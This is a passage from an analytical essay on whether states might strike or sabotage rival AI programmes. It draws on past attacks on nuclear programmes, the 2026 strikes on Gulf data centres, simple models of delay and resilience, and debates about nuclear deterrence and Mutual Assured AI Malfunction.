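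The attack also prevented inspectors from gathering information about a new Iranian enrichment plant. Iran had told the IAEA in June 2025 that the plant was in the Isfahan complex, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). More than a year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

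In his State of the Union address in February 2026, Trump said that Iran had restarted its programme. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger war with hundreds of air strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Israeli officials called the war preemptive, but as a response to Iran's nuclear programme it was preventive, because Iran was not preparing a nuclear attack. Officials also cited Iranian missiles, attacks by militias allied with Iran and the killing of protesters. Because the war had so many aims, including regime change, it is a poor test of what a strike on a nuclear programme can do. Still, eight months after strikes that Trump said had destroyed the programme, he considered it dangerous enough to help justify a war.

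Iran retaliated in 2026 by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage through which much of the world's oil travels, as Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that it might. The closure caused a global fuel crisis. Iran also fired missiles and drones at American allies in the Gulf, and some of the targets were data centres. By November the Pentagon put American military spending on the war at 48.3 billion dollars. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the midterm elections, but Trump said that he would do it again.

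A memorandum signed on 17 June was meant to end the fighting. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it gave his inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to admit them, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council, and in October Grossi urged Iran at a council meeting to grant access at once, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

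As of mid-November, the Bushehr power plant was the only site inspectors had recently visited. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that the IAEA said it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material to other uses. The agency had also noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran stores enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association suggests that the agency may fear Iran is moving some of this uranium towards the uninspected plant. According to Outlook India, Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. Iran also says it remains within the Non-Proliferation Treaty and denies wanting a bomb.

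A further attack on Iran is possible. CBS News reported on 20 November that the United States and Israel were considering a new offensive, according to JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026). Lebanon24's *Despite the mediators' efforts, no serious talks with Iran* reports that an American official told Axios soon afterwards that there were no serious talks with Iran, and that Trump said he would not decide on his next steps before the new year. Iran wants the United States to lift its sanctions and naval blockade first.

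Nobody can yet say how long the attacks of 2025 and 2026 delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Iran has not tested a bomb since, but that doesn't show a delay, because it had not tested one before the attacks either. The bombing destroyed equipment and killed experts, but it also ended the inspections that would have shown whether Iran was using what remained, and it killed a leader who had publicly forbidden nuclear weapons on religious grounds. Iran's new leaders may conclude that a bomb would have protected them, or that trying to build one would bring another war.

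Other governments may also draw lessons from such attacks. The strategist Matthew Kroenig argued after the 2025 strikes on Iran that leaders elsewhere would now expect a secret weapons programme to lead to a devastating confrontation with the United States. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* rejects his argument. Leaders may draw a different lesson from North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and has not been attacked.

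### What the record can support

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What the attacker knew | Feared shift in power | Feared retaliation | Effect on the programme | Target's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Little about sites or pace | End of the American monopoly | Invasion of Western Europe | No attack | Tested in 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | Some sites, but not the bomb's fuel | Limited | War in Asia | No attack | Tested in 1964 |
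| North Korea, 1994 | Main plutonium site | A hostile nuclear state | Destruction of Seoul | Deal froze plutonium for about eight years | Tested in 2006 |
| Iraq, 1981 | One reactor of disputed purpose | A threat to Israel's existence | Little | Slower technical route | Larger secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | One reactor, no known weapons plant | A second hostile nuclear state | Limited | Reactor never rebuilt, as far as is known | Hid the remains |
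| Iran, Stuxnet | Details of the control equipment | An Iranian bomb | Little if nobody traced it | Almost none to two years | Repaired and expanded |
| Iraq, 2003 | False reports | A revived weapons programme | Chemical attack on troops | No programme to delay | Insurgency after defeat |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Much before June 2025, less since | An Iranian bomb | Missiles and closure of Hormuz | Unknown | Retaliated and shut out inspectors |

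These cases do not show how often an attack on a nuclear programme would work, because governments choose their targets. Suppose that 20 programmes out of 100 depend on one known site, where a strike works 80 per cent of the time, and that the other 80 have many sites, where it works 20 per cent of the time. A strike on a programme picked at random would succeed 32 per cent of the time. But if states attack ten of the easy targets and two of the hard ones, about 70 per cent of their attacks will succeed. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria were each against a single building, like the easy targets in this example.

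Selection effects can also make attacks look less effective than they are. Governments may attack the rivals they consider most determined, whose programmes would have grown quickly anyway. Some leaders may never start a programme because they fear an attack, and a list of strikes leaves out those successes. Successful sabotage may also stay secret. Only two peacetime bombings took place before 2025, so a different judgement about Osirak would change the result for half the cases.

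A few lessons are still likely to apply to AI. Attackers did best when the programme depended on one site or one foreign supplier, when they knew where the important equipment was, and when the target state lacked the experts to rebuild. They also tended to learn less about a programme after attacking it. Inspectors in Iran at least know they are looking for a quantity of uranium, which they could weigh if Iran let them in. After an attack on an AI programme, inspectors might have nothing comparable to measure.

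There is least evidence about attacks on states that already have nuclear weapons, such as the United States and China. Fuhrmann lists several occasions when states considered such an attack, including a Soviet plan to strike Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, but almost none when they carried one out. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991, and Iran targeted it in 2025. Both countries were already under heavy bombardment by Israel or the United States, so they had much less to lose than a government deciding in peacetime whether to start a war.

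## Could an attack stop an AI programme?

Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria each destroyed a single reactor that the country could not easily replace. An AI programme depends on computing sites, electricity, a supply of chips, the files that hold its trained models, and people who know how to build more. An attacker might destroy one of these and leave the rest intact, so any delay would depend on how long the missing part takes to replace and whether the programme can manage without it.

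### What an attack might destroy

The replacement times in the table are rough and assume that the attacker does not strike again.

| Part of the programme | How concentrated it is | Time to replace it | What might survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing sites | A few very large sites for training, many smaller ones for other work | Months to a few years | Other sites that can take over some of the work |
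| Electricity | A few connections for each large site | Days for simple repairs, years for some large equipment | Backup generators and undamaged chips |
| Chip production | A handful of advanced factories worldwide | Several years | Chips already delivered |
| Model files | Small enough to copy in full | Hours with a copy, months of training without one | Copies in other places |
| Knowledge | Spread across many people, firms and publications | Years to train an expert | Almost all of it |

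Computing sites are the most exposed part of an AI programme. Their guards and fences keep out intruders but not missiles, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). An attack on the power supply can also shut a site down, but it leaves the chips undamaged, so the site can restart once the operator finds another source of electricity.

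Chip production is the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Losing TSMC's factories would do lasting damage to any programme that relied on them. But many countries buy from the same factories, so an attacker could cripple its own programme or those of its allies. The chips already in its rival's data centres would also keep working.

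A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which a developer can copy like any other file. Foreign governments may also hold stolen copies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that preventing determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Destroying a laboratory might therefore not eliminate its model, although a stolen copy would not help the developer recover.

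Knowledge is the hardest part of an AI programme to destroy. The best engineers may number only in the hundreds, but they have published many of their methods, and their colleagues and competitors know many of the others.

### How many months an attack would gain

Suppose that a programme's computing power doubles every T months, and that an attack removes a fraction f of it. If the remainder goes on doubling at the same rate, the delay in months is

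T × log₂[1/(1 − f)].

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to make up the loss. If computing power doubles every year, losing half of it delays the programme by one doubling, or 12 months. Losing three quarters delays it by 24 months, as in the earlier example of a strike that only postpones a shift in power.

This formula assumes that the attack reduces future growth in the same proportion as existing capacity. That might be true if the attack also damaged the programme's suppliers or frightened off its investors. Otherwise the new chips would still arrive. Suppose a programme has 100 units of computing power, plans to have 200 in a year and 400 in two years, and loses 50 in an attack. If every later delivery arrives on time and there is a building to house it, the programme stays 50 units behind its plan and reaches 400 units after 26 months instead of 24.

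Better methods also shorten the delay, because they let a developer do the same work with fewer chips. If they double the useful work per chip each year, and the number of chips also doubles each year, the programme's effective computing power doubles every six months. The next table compares the delays in months.

| Share of computing power destroyed | Remaining power doubles every year | Methods improve as well | All new chips still arrive on time |
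|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 90% | 40 | 20 | 3.5 |

(The last column holds methods constant and measures the delay in reaching 400 units.)

Even destroying 90 per cent of a programme's chips would delay it by less than four months if its supply of new chips continued. An attacker that wanted a delay of years would have to interrupt that supply or keep attacking. Destroying half the programme's computing power every year would stop its growth if it otherwise doubled every year, but that would be a long air campaign against a rival that could strike back. If the rival also destroyed half of the attacker's computing power, both programmes would lose 12 months and the gap between them would not change.

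A government could also move chips from other work. If its most advanced project used only 20 of the country's 100 units, an attacker would have to destroy more than 80 before the project ran short. In practice the shortage would come sooner, because chips training a large model must exchange data constantly, and chips scattered across small sites do this badly.

### When the model or the methods survive

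Suppose a training run needs 12 months on a large group of chips, and an attack destroys half the chips after nine months. If the developer has kept a copy of the partly trained model, the remaining three months' work takes six months, and the run finishes three months late. If no copy survives, the developer has to start again with half the chips, which takes 24 months, and the run finishes 21 months late. Destroying every copy of the model therefore makes the delay seven times as long, but a developer can cheaply prevent this by keeping a copy somewhere else.

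The same goes for secret sabotage. If someone corrupts a training run and the developer notices two months later, it can return to a copy saved before the intrusion and lose about two months. The loss is greater if the developer cannot tell when the corruption began and no longer trusts any of its copies.

Once training is complete, an attack on the computing sites may come too late. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio notes that training an AI system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, but that the finished system could run in parallel as the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of the chips but a copy of the model survived, its owner could still run the equivalent of tens of thousands of workers. Because the system Bengio describes can do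 AI research, it might also find ways to need fewer chips.

Losing the methods would be more serious. In the middle column of the table, a programme that loses half its chips is delayed by six months. If it also lost the last two years of improvements to its methods, it would have only an eighth of its former effective computing power, and the delay would be 18 months. But an attacker has no obvious way to make a whole research community forget what it has learned.

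An attack is therefore most effective before the rival finishes training its model, but the nuclear record suggests that governments tend to hold back until a programme looks close to success. A government that waited for that moment with an AI programme might miss it.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

No state is known to have bombed a rival's frontier AI programme. The closest evidence comes from Iran's war with the United States and Israel, which included the first wartime strikes on commercial data centres. According to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), drones hit sites belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, early on 1 March, a day after the war began.

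Amazon confirmed that drones directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

Amazon builds its cloud to survive accidents. Each region has at least three separate zones, and if one data centre fails, others take over its work. This protects customers well as long as failures are independent. If each of three zones had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, two or more would fail in the same year only about once in 3,400 years. But an attacker can hit several zones on the same night. The March strikes impaired two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. Amazon later admitted that the damage was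 more than its system could withstand, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026).

In March Amazon said recovery would take at least a day. On 15 September it still could not restore service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers had permanently lost any data they had not moved from the Bahrain region and from one of the three UAE zones, though most had already moved their work, some using backups. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027.

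These six months are a poor guide to how fast a frontier AI programme could recover. The war continued, and Amazon could serve many customers from other regions, so it had little reason to rush new equipment into range of Iranian missiles. A government that feared losing an AI race would have more reason to hurry.

Iran attacked again later in the year. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April. On 21 July Iran claimed another missile strike in Bahrain. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that Amazon declined to comment but satellite images showed extensive damage. CNN dates the first attack on this site to 30 April, but it may mean the second site, since Amazon had already reported damage in Bahrain in March. By early August,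 CNN counted at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked, including one in Iran.

Iran said that it had struck the Bahrain site in July because Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon does share in a large Pentagon cloud contract, but that does not show that the Bahrain site did military work. An analysis by the Iranian news agency Mehr argues more broadly that a data centre loses its civilian immunity if its computing power also serves military aims. Two other points remain uncertain:

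- Amazon did not name the attacker in March, and Tom's Hardware could not say at the time whether Iran had aimed at the company's sites on purpose. Iran's later threats and claims make this more likely, but they don't prove it.
- Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, claimed that attacks on Gulf data centres would cause a massive crash in the American stock market. Analysts quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* expected serious regional harm, but no collapse of the American economy or of global networks.

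None of Iran's stated reasons for the strikes concerned stopping a rival from reaching AGI. The damaged sites provided ordinary cloud services to businesses, universities and government departments, and Iran attacked them during a war in which it was also hitting refineries and other economic targets. The strikes show that a state can put commercial data centres out of use for months, but not that it can hold back a national AI programme. EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of AI infrastructure projects in the Gulf had generally continued, although insurance costs had risen sharply.

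### How easy is sabotage?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that sabotaging a rival's AI project would be relatively easy. The available methods range from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on infrastructure. The Gulf strikes support part of this claim, since Iran used drones to disable sites that cost far more than the drones did.

Delaney and Peter Wildeford, another AI policy researcher, doubt that sabotage would be enough to stop a rival from advancing. Mazarr gives a military reason for the same doubt, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Iran's targets, by contrast, were a short flight away, in small countries that could not threaten it with nuclear retaliation.

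Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that an attacker does not need to hit hundreds of targets if only a few sites can train the most advanced models. Suppose five sites hold 60 per cent of the rival's useful computing power and an attack destroys all five. The rival loses about 16 months by the first method in the table, with power doubling every year. If its new chips keep arriving on time, it loses less than two and a half months. Either delay might be enough for an attacker that needed only a few months to finish its own system, but would be of little use to one that wanted to keep its rival from ever building superintelligence.

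AI programmes may also become less concentrated. Mazarr expects computing power to come increasingly from complex networks of linked chips, and progress to come from many approaches instead of one. If he is right, there will be fewer targets whose loss would hold up the whole programme. The claim that sabotage is easy is therefore more plausible for a single project at a known site than for a large country with several competing developers.

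### Making an attack pointless

A state that fears an attack can try to ensure that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller, two RAND researchers, recommend such a policy for the United States and call it AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond, and they take inspiration from developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolved.

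The first part reduces a rival's reason to attack the United States. The second could reduce America's own reason to attack, because a country that can cope with a rival's new weapons has less need to destroy the laboratories behind them. Frelinger and Mueller want Rideout to help the United States avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options open as possible. They do not offer it as a way to win the race or slow it down.

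Resilience could include the measures Mazarr lists, such as hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, hardening and actively defending them, and building spare capacity. The UAE is already considering some of these. It had planned a single five-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials now expect to spread most of it across the country, add air defences and backup power, and put some halls underground or inside mountains. G42, the Emirati firm leading the project, says work is progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or timetable.

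Spare capacity to survive an attack would be expensive. A programme that wants to keep one gigawatt of computing capacity after losing half its sites has to build two. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi project costs about 30 billion dollars, so at that price the spare gigawatt would cost another 30 billion, before any spending on tunnels or interceptors. The extra sites could recover some of the money by doing useful work in peacetime. But chips that are far apart exchange data more slowly, so dispersed sites would be better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Physical protection also has limits. Philip Wray, an insurance executive quoted by CNN, describes data centres as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, which their owners can do little to protect against bombs and drones.

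Resilience can also conflict with security and openness. Each additional copy of a model protects it against destruction but gives spies another chance to steal it. Underground and hidden sites are harder to bomb but also harder for a rival to count, so they would weaken the checks on computing power that Kreps suggests. A rival that saw a country burying its data centres might also conclude that the country was preparing to ignore threats and build a system that would dominate everyone else.

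In the earlier examples of when a strike is worthwhile, a low chance of success ruled out a strike with a large downside for the attacker, but not sabotage with almost none. Rideout would therefore do more to prevent missile strikes than to prevent untraceable intrusions with little downside.

Resilience also takes years to build, and during that time a rival may decide that it is running out of time to attack successfully. Suppose that the rival would lose 10 if the programme succeeded and 2 by striking, and that a strike has a 90 per cent chance of working today but only a 10 per cent chance once the new defences are ready. A rival that is 50 per cent sure of the danger expects to lose 5 if it does nothing, so it gains 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 on average by striking now, whereas a later strike would gain 0.1 × 5 − 2 = −1.5. This gives it a reason to strike now rather than wait for better intelligence.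 A government could reduce this risk by starting early, while its AI programme still seems too far from success to be worth attacking, and by first making cheap changes that work quickly, such as storing copies of its models in several places.

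## Would a lead in AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Dispersed data centres and spare chips make an attack on an AI programme less useful, and nuclear weapons may also make it less necessary. If a nuclear-armed state stays safe from conquest however far it falls behind in AI, it has much less reason to attack the leader's laboratories.

In the earlier example, a state would lose 10 if its rival succeeded and 2 if it struck, so it would strike if it thought the rival's success more than 20 per cent likely. If its nuclear forces would still protect its independence, the rival's success might cause it to lose only 3, mostly in trade and influence abroad. It would then strike only if it thought that success more than 67 per cent likely. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if AGI undermines deterrence, the race is dangerous whoever wins, because states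 will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

### What keeps a weaker nuclear state safe

A state's protection depends on a secure second strike, the ability of its nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate. The number of warheads matters less than whether an enemy can find and destroy them all. The United States divides its forces among missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that can move between hiding places. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how well these forces would withstand AI.

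Strategic stability exists when no state sees an advantage in striking first or in rushing to build arms. It usually depends on both sides having secure second-strike forces. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war is still possible under such conditions, but only if a government deliberately chooses it because its core interests are threatened.

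In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating that enemy's army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Before 1945 a country in its position would have needed a powerful ally. Winter-Levy puts the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over North Korea at a thousand to one, yet the two countries still cannot force its government to give up what it values most. Even if AI made the American economy ten times larger, North Korea could still retaliate.

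Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a state's territory and government much better than its interests in distant places.

### What a leading state would have to do

Fearon argues that a leading state could escape this situation only with a first strike that disarmed its rival or an almost perfect defence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also consider an attack on the networks that carry launch orders. Fearon expects such damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may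 order retaliation. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the general staff stopped responding during a nuclear attack.

A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Suppose there are 200 targets, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, and on average two targets survive.

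| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 20 | All 200 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | Below 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 82% | 13% | Below 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 200 targets, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 1,900. It would also have to know that its failure rate was this low. If it could practise on single targets, it would need about 5,700 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident. Fearon points out that nobody can rehearse the real operation, which would involve thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles, software and people. The attacker would have to rely on simulations based on guesses about what its rival works hard to hide. Cyberattacks on launch networks are no easier to test. Winter-Levy notes that a trial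 on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

The rival can also make its launchers harder to find and destroy, and it does not need AGI to do so. If it hides 200 launchers among 600 convincing decoys, and the attacker has weapons for only 400 targets, about 100 launchers survive even if every weapon hits its target. A commander can also choose a launcher's route by tossing a coin in private, so that no AI system can predict the route before the order goes out.

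A state that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could place nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle small ones into its enemy's cities. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon appears to doubt that AI could also detect every smuggled device. He concedes that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders, but he considers this fanciful.

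### Submarines, missile defence and the limits of computing

Submarines are usually the hardest targets to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies listen for submarines instead, but the ocean is noisy and distorts sound. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI might improve the search by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of faint wakes. A rival could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker that missed one submarine would gain very little.

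Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, examines this kind of search in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). In Fearon's summary, combining the data from all the sensors may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could finish in time. The attacker has to work out which faint signals come from the same object. With ten objects and two sensors, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the readings. A third sensor raises the number to about 13 trillion, and decoys raise it further. Geist doubts that even quantum computers would overcome the problem.

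Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. Computers often find good answers to intractable problems without checking every combination, and proofs of intractability usually concern exact answers in the hardest cases. But a good approximate answer still contains errors, and a disarming strike can tolerate almost none. Geist's argument is therefore more persuasive as a reason for an attacker to doubt its results than as proof that AI could never find most of a rival's weapons. Lalwani adds another of Geist's points, that AI could also help the defender design better deceptions.

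Missile defence has to succeed just as often. An American system would have less than 30 minutes to track and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. If 200 arrived and the system had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, its chance of stopping them all would again be 13 per cent. Attackers can add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. Winter-Levy cites American discussion of spending about 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

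Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses some of the time. Germany's attack on France in 1940 succeeded, but the French and British could have cut off the advancing army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AI system might have identified the attack as Germany's best option, but that would not have made it less risky. If the opponent has nuclear weapons, a state that takes such a gamble and fails might have its cities destroyed.

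### How a large lead might still break deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been expense. The paper uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 by doing most of the engineering and paperwork, the advantage would reverse. The leading state could then afford thousands of interceptors in orbit, satellites that search for submarines, and underwater drones that follow them, while its rival still paid the old prices.

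Pimpale expects a smaller change than the one in this example, with AI cutting the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to 1 million dollars, the same as the missile. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold reduction would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale thinks that is possible because, for example, an instrument that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over 100,000 dollars but contain parts worth only a few thousand.

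His case is stronger when several advances work together, because a defence can make up for an imperfect strike. If each of the 200 targets is a launcher with one warhead, and interceptors stop 90 per cent of the warheads that survive, the chance that none gets through rises from 13 to 82 per cent. Cyberattacks might also disrupt the rival's warning systems while fast missiles arrived from nearby submarines. But if even one of the rival's submarines survived with 200 warheads, about 20 would get past the same defence.

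The figure of 13 per cent also assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. Pimpale expects the same radar satellites to find both submarines and mobile launchers, so if they worked against some targets, they would probably work against most. Suppose the whole system has a 95 per cent chance of working as designed, in which case it destroys each target with a probability of 99.99 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the rival has found a flaw that reduces this probability to 80 per cent. Each target still has about a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed overall, and on average two still survive, but the chance of destroying all 200 rises from 13 to 93 per cent.

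This is a serious objection to the simple calculation, but a weaker one to Fearon's point about testing. If the rival has found the flaw, about 40 weapons survive. An attacker that cannot rehearse the operation has little way of knowing whether the chance of such a flaw is 5 or 50 per cent.

Some strategists also deny that an attacker needs to destroy a rival's entire arsenal. Winter-Levy describes a view called damage limitation, long part of American policy, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, if AI let the United States destroy 90 per cent of a rival's arsenal, American threats would become more believable. Most academic theorists answer that the remaining 10 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still devastate the United States. How much damage a government would accept depends on its leaders and on what they are fighting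 over, so better technology cannot settle this dispute. Doubts about mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, are also older than today's AI. Two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending and repeated the warning in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*.

### If the defender cannot adapt in time

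A countermeasure is useful only if it is ready before the attack. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. If a rival discovered a weakness that required such a change, the warhead would remain vulnerable for about a decade, even if the United States learned of the problem at once.

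A state might not learn that its nuclear arsenal had become vulnerable. A rival that filled the ocean with sensors would attract attention, but Winter-Levy points out that it could get much better at analysing data it already collects without anyone noticing. The Cold War offers a partial precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, though the United States never came close to being able to destroy its whole arsenal.

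Many countermeasures take much less than ten years. A state can put nets over roads, build decoys or move its launchers more often without matching its rival's AI. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some the United States has developed but never deployed, though they accept that this could start an arms race. The attacker would also need time to turn a discovery into a working military plan. The danger is greatest if AI improves from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy expects political and institutional obstacles to remain even then, but Lalwani says such a jump could change their assessment.

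### Power gained without conquest

A state can lose a great deal without being invaded. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over that war. A state with a large lead in AI might win many conflicts in which its rivals would not risk nuclear war. If China had that lead, it could expand in the South China Sea. The United States would probably keep its own territory but lose much of its ability to use force abroad.

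Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent, but he expects it to help defenders more on the whole, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. A state that leads in AI might also use its wealth, cyberattacks or propaganda to pressure a nuclear-armed rival without an army. Winter-Levy considers the record of such methods very mixed when the target cares strongly about the issue.

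Losses of this kind are closer to the 3 in the opening example than to the 10. Losses that small make a missile strike hard to justify, but a cyberattack that meant a loss of 0.5 to the attacker would be worthwhile above a probability of 17 per cent. Nuclear deterrence may therefore remove much of the motive for open war over AI but leave a motive for secret sabotage.

### When leaders do not believe the reassuring argument

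In Mueller's view, leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. Suppose Fearon is right and the lagging state would lose only 3 if its rival succeeded, but its leaders think AI might overcome their deterrent, in which case they would lose 10. If they also think their rival has an even chance of success, a strike that loses them 2 looks worthwhile once they put the chance that Fearon is wrong above one in seven. They would then accept a loss of 2 to avoid an actual expected loss of 1.5.

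In this example, Fearon therefore has to make leaders at least 86 per cent sure that he is right about technology that does not exist yet. The bargaining model also depends on leaders' beliefs about the future, since a declining state responds to the shift in power it expects.

Leaders of the more advanced state can make the opposite mistake and trust their own AI too much. Horowitz describes "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when they underrate it. He writes about AI systems built for particular tasks, but the pattern could apply to a system that appeared to have located every Chinese missile. Lalwani doubts that an American president would accept such a result without question. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when no other country had nuclear weapons, and a leader today would risk retaliation that President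 Truman did not face before 1949.

A state that doubts its second strike has options besides attacking. It can build more submarines or decoys without having to trust its rival's promises. But some quicker measures are dangerous. Goldstein and Salib suggest that states might let more people order a launch or install "dead hand" systems that fire automatically, and either could lead to an accidental launch in a crisis. Horowitz likewise expects states with less confidence in their second strike to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A false belief that AI had defeated deterrence could therefore weaken strategic stability even if no one attacked a data centre.

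Weisiger concludes that military AI will be politically destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about how soon it will matter. Lalwani recommends that governments speak carefully about racing to build a wonder weapon. Such talk may win funding at home, but a rival may take it as evidence that its own deterrent is in danger.

Timing could still push a frightened government towards a strike. An attack on an AI programme is most effective before the rival finishes training, as Pimpale also argues, but the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones would come later. A government that accepted this reasoning would have to decide whether to attack without yet knowing whether its submarines were at risk.

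## Can the threat of sabotage deter a bid for AI dominance?

Instead of attacking a rival's AI programme or waiting, a government that fears the programme can warn that it will disrupt it if the work goes too far, and hope that the rival stops short. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a version of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

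### What would trigger sabotage, and what form it would take

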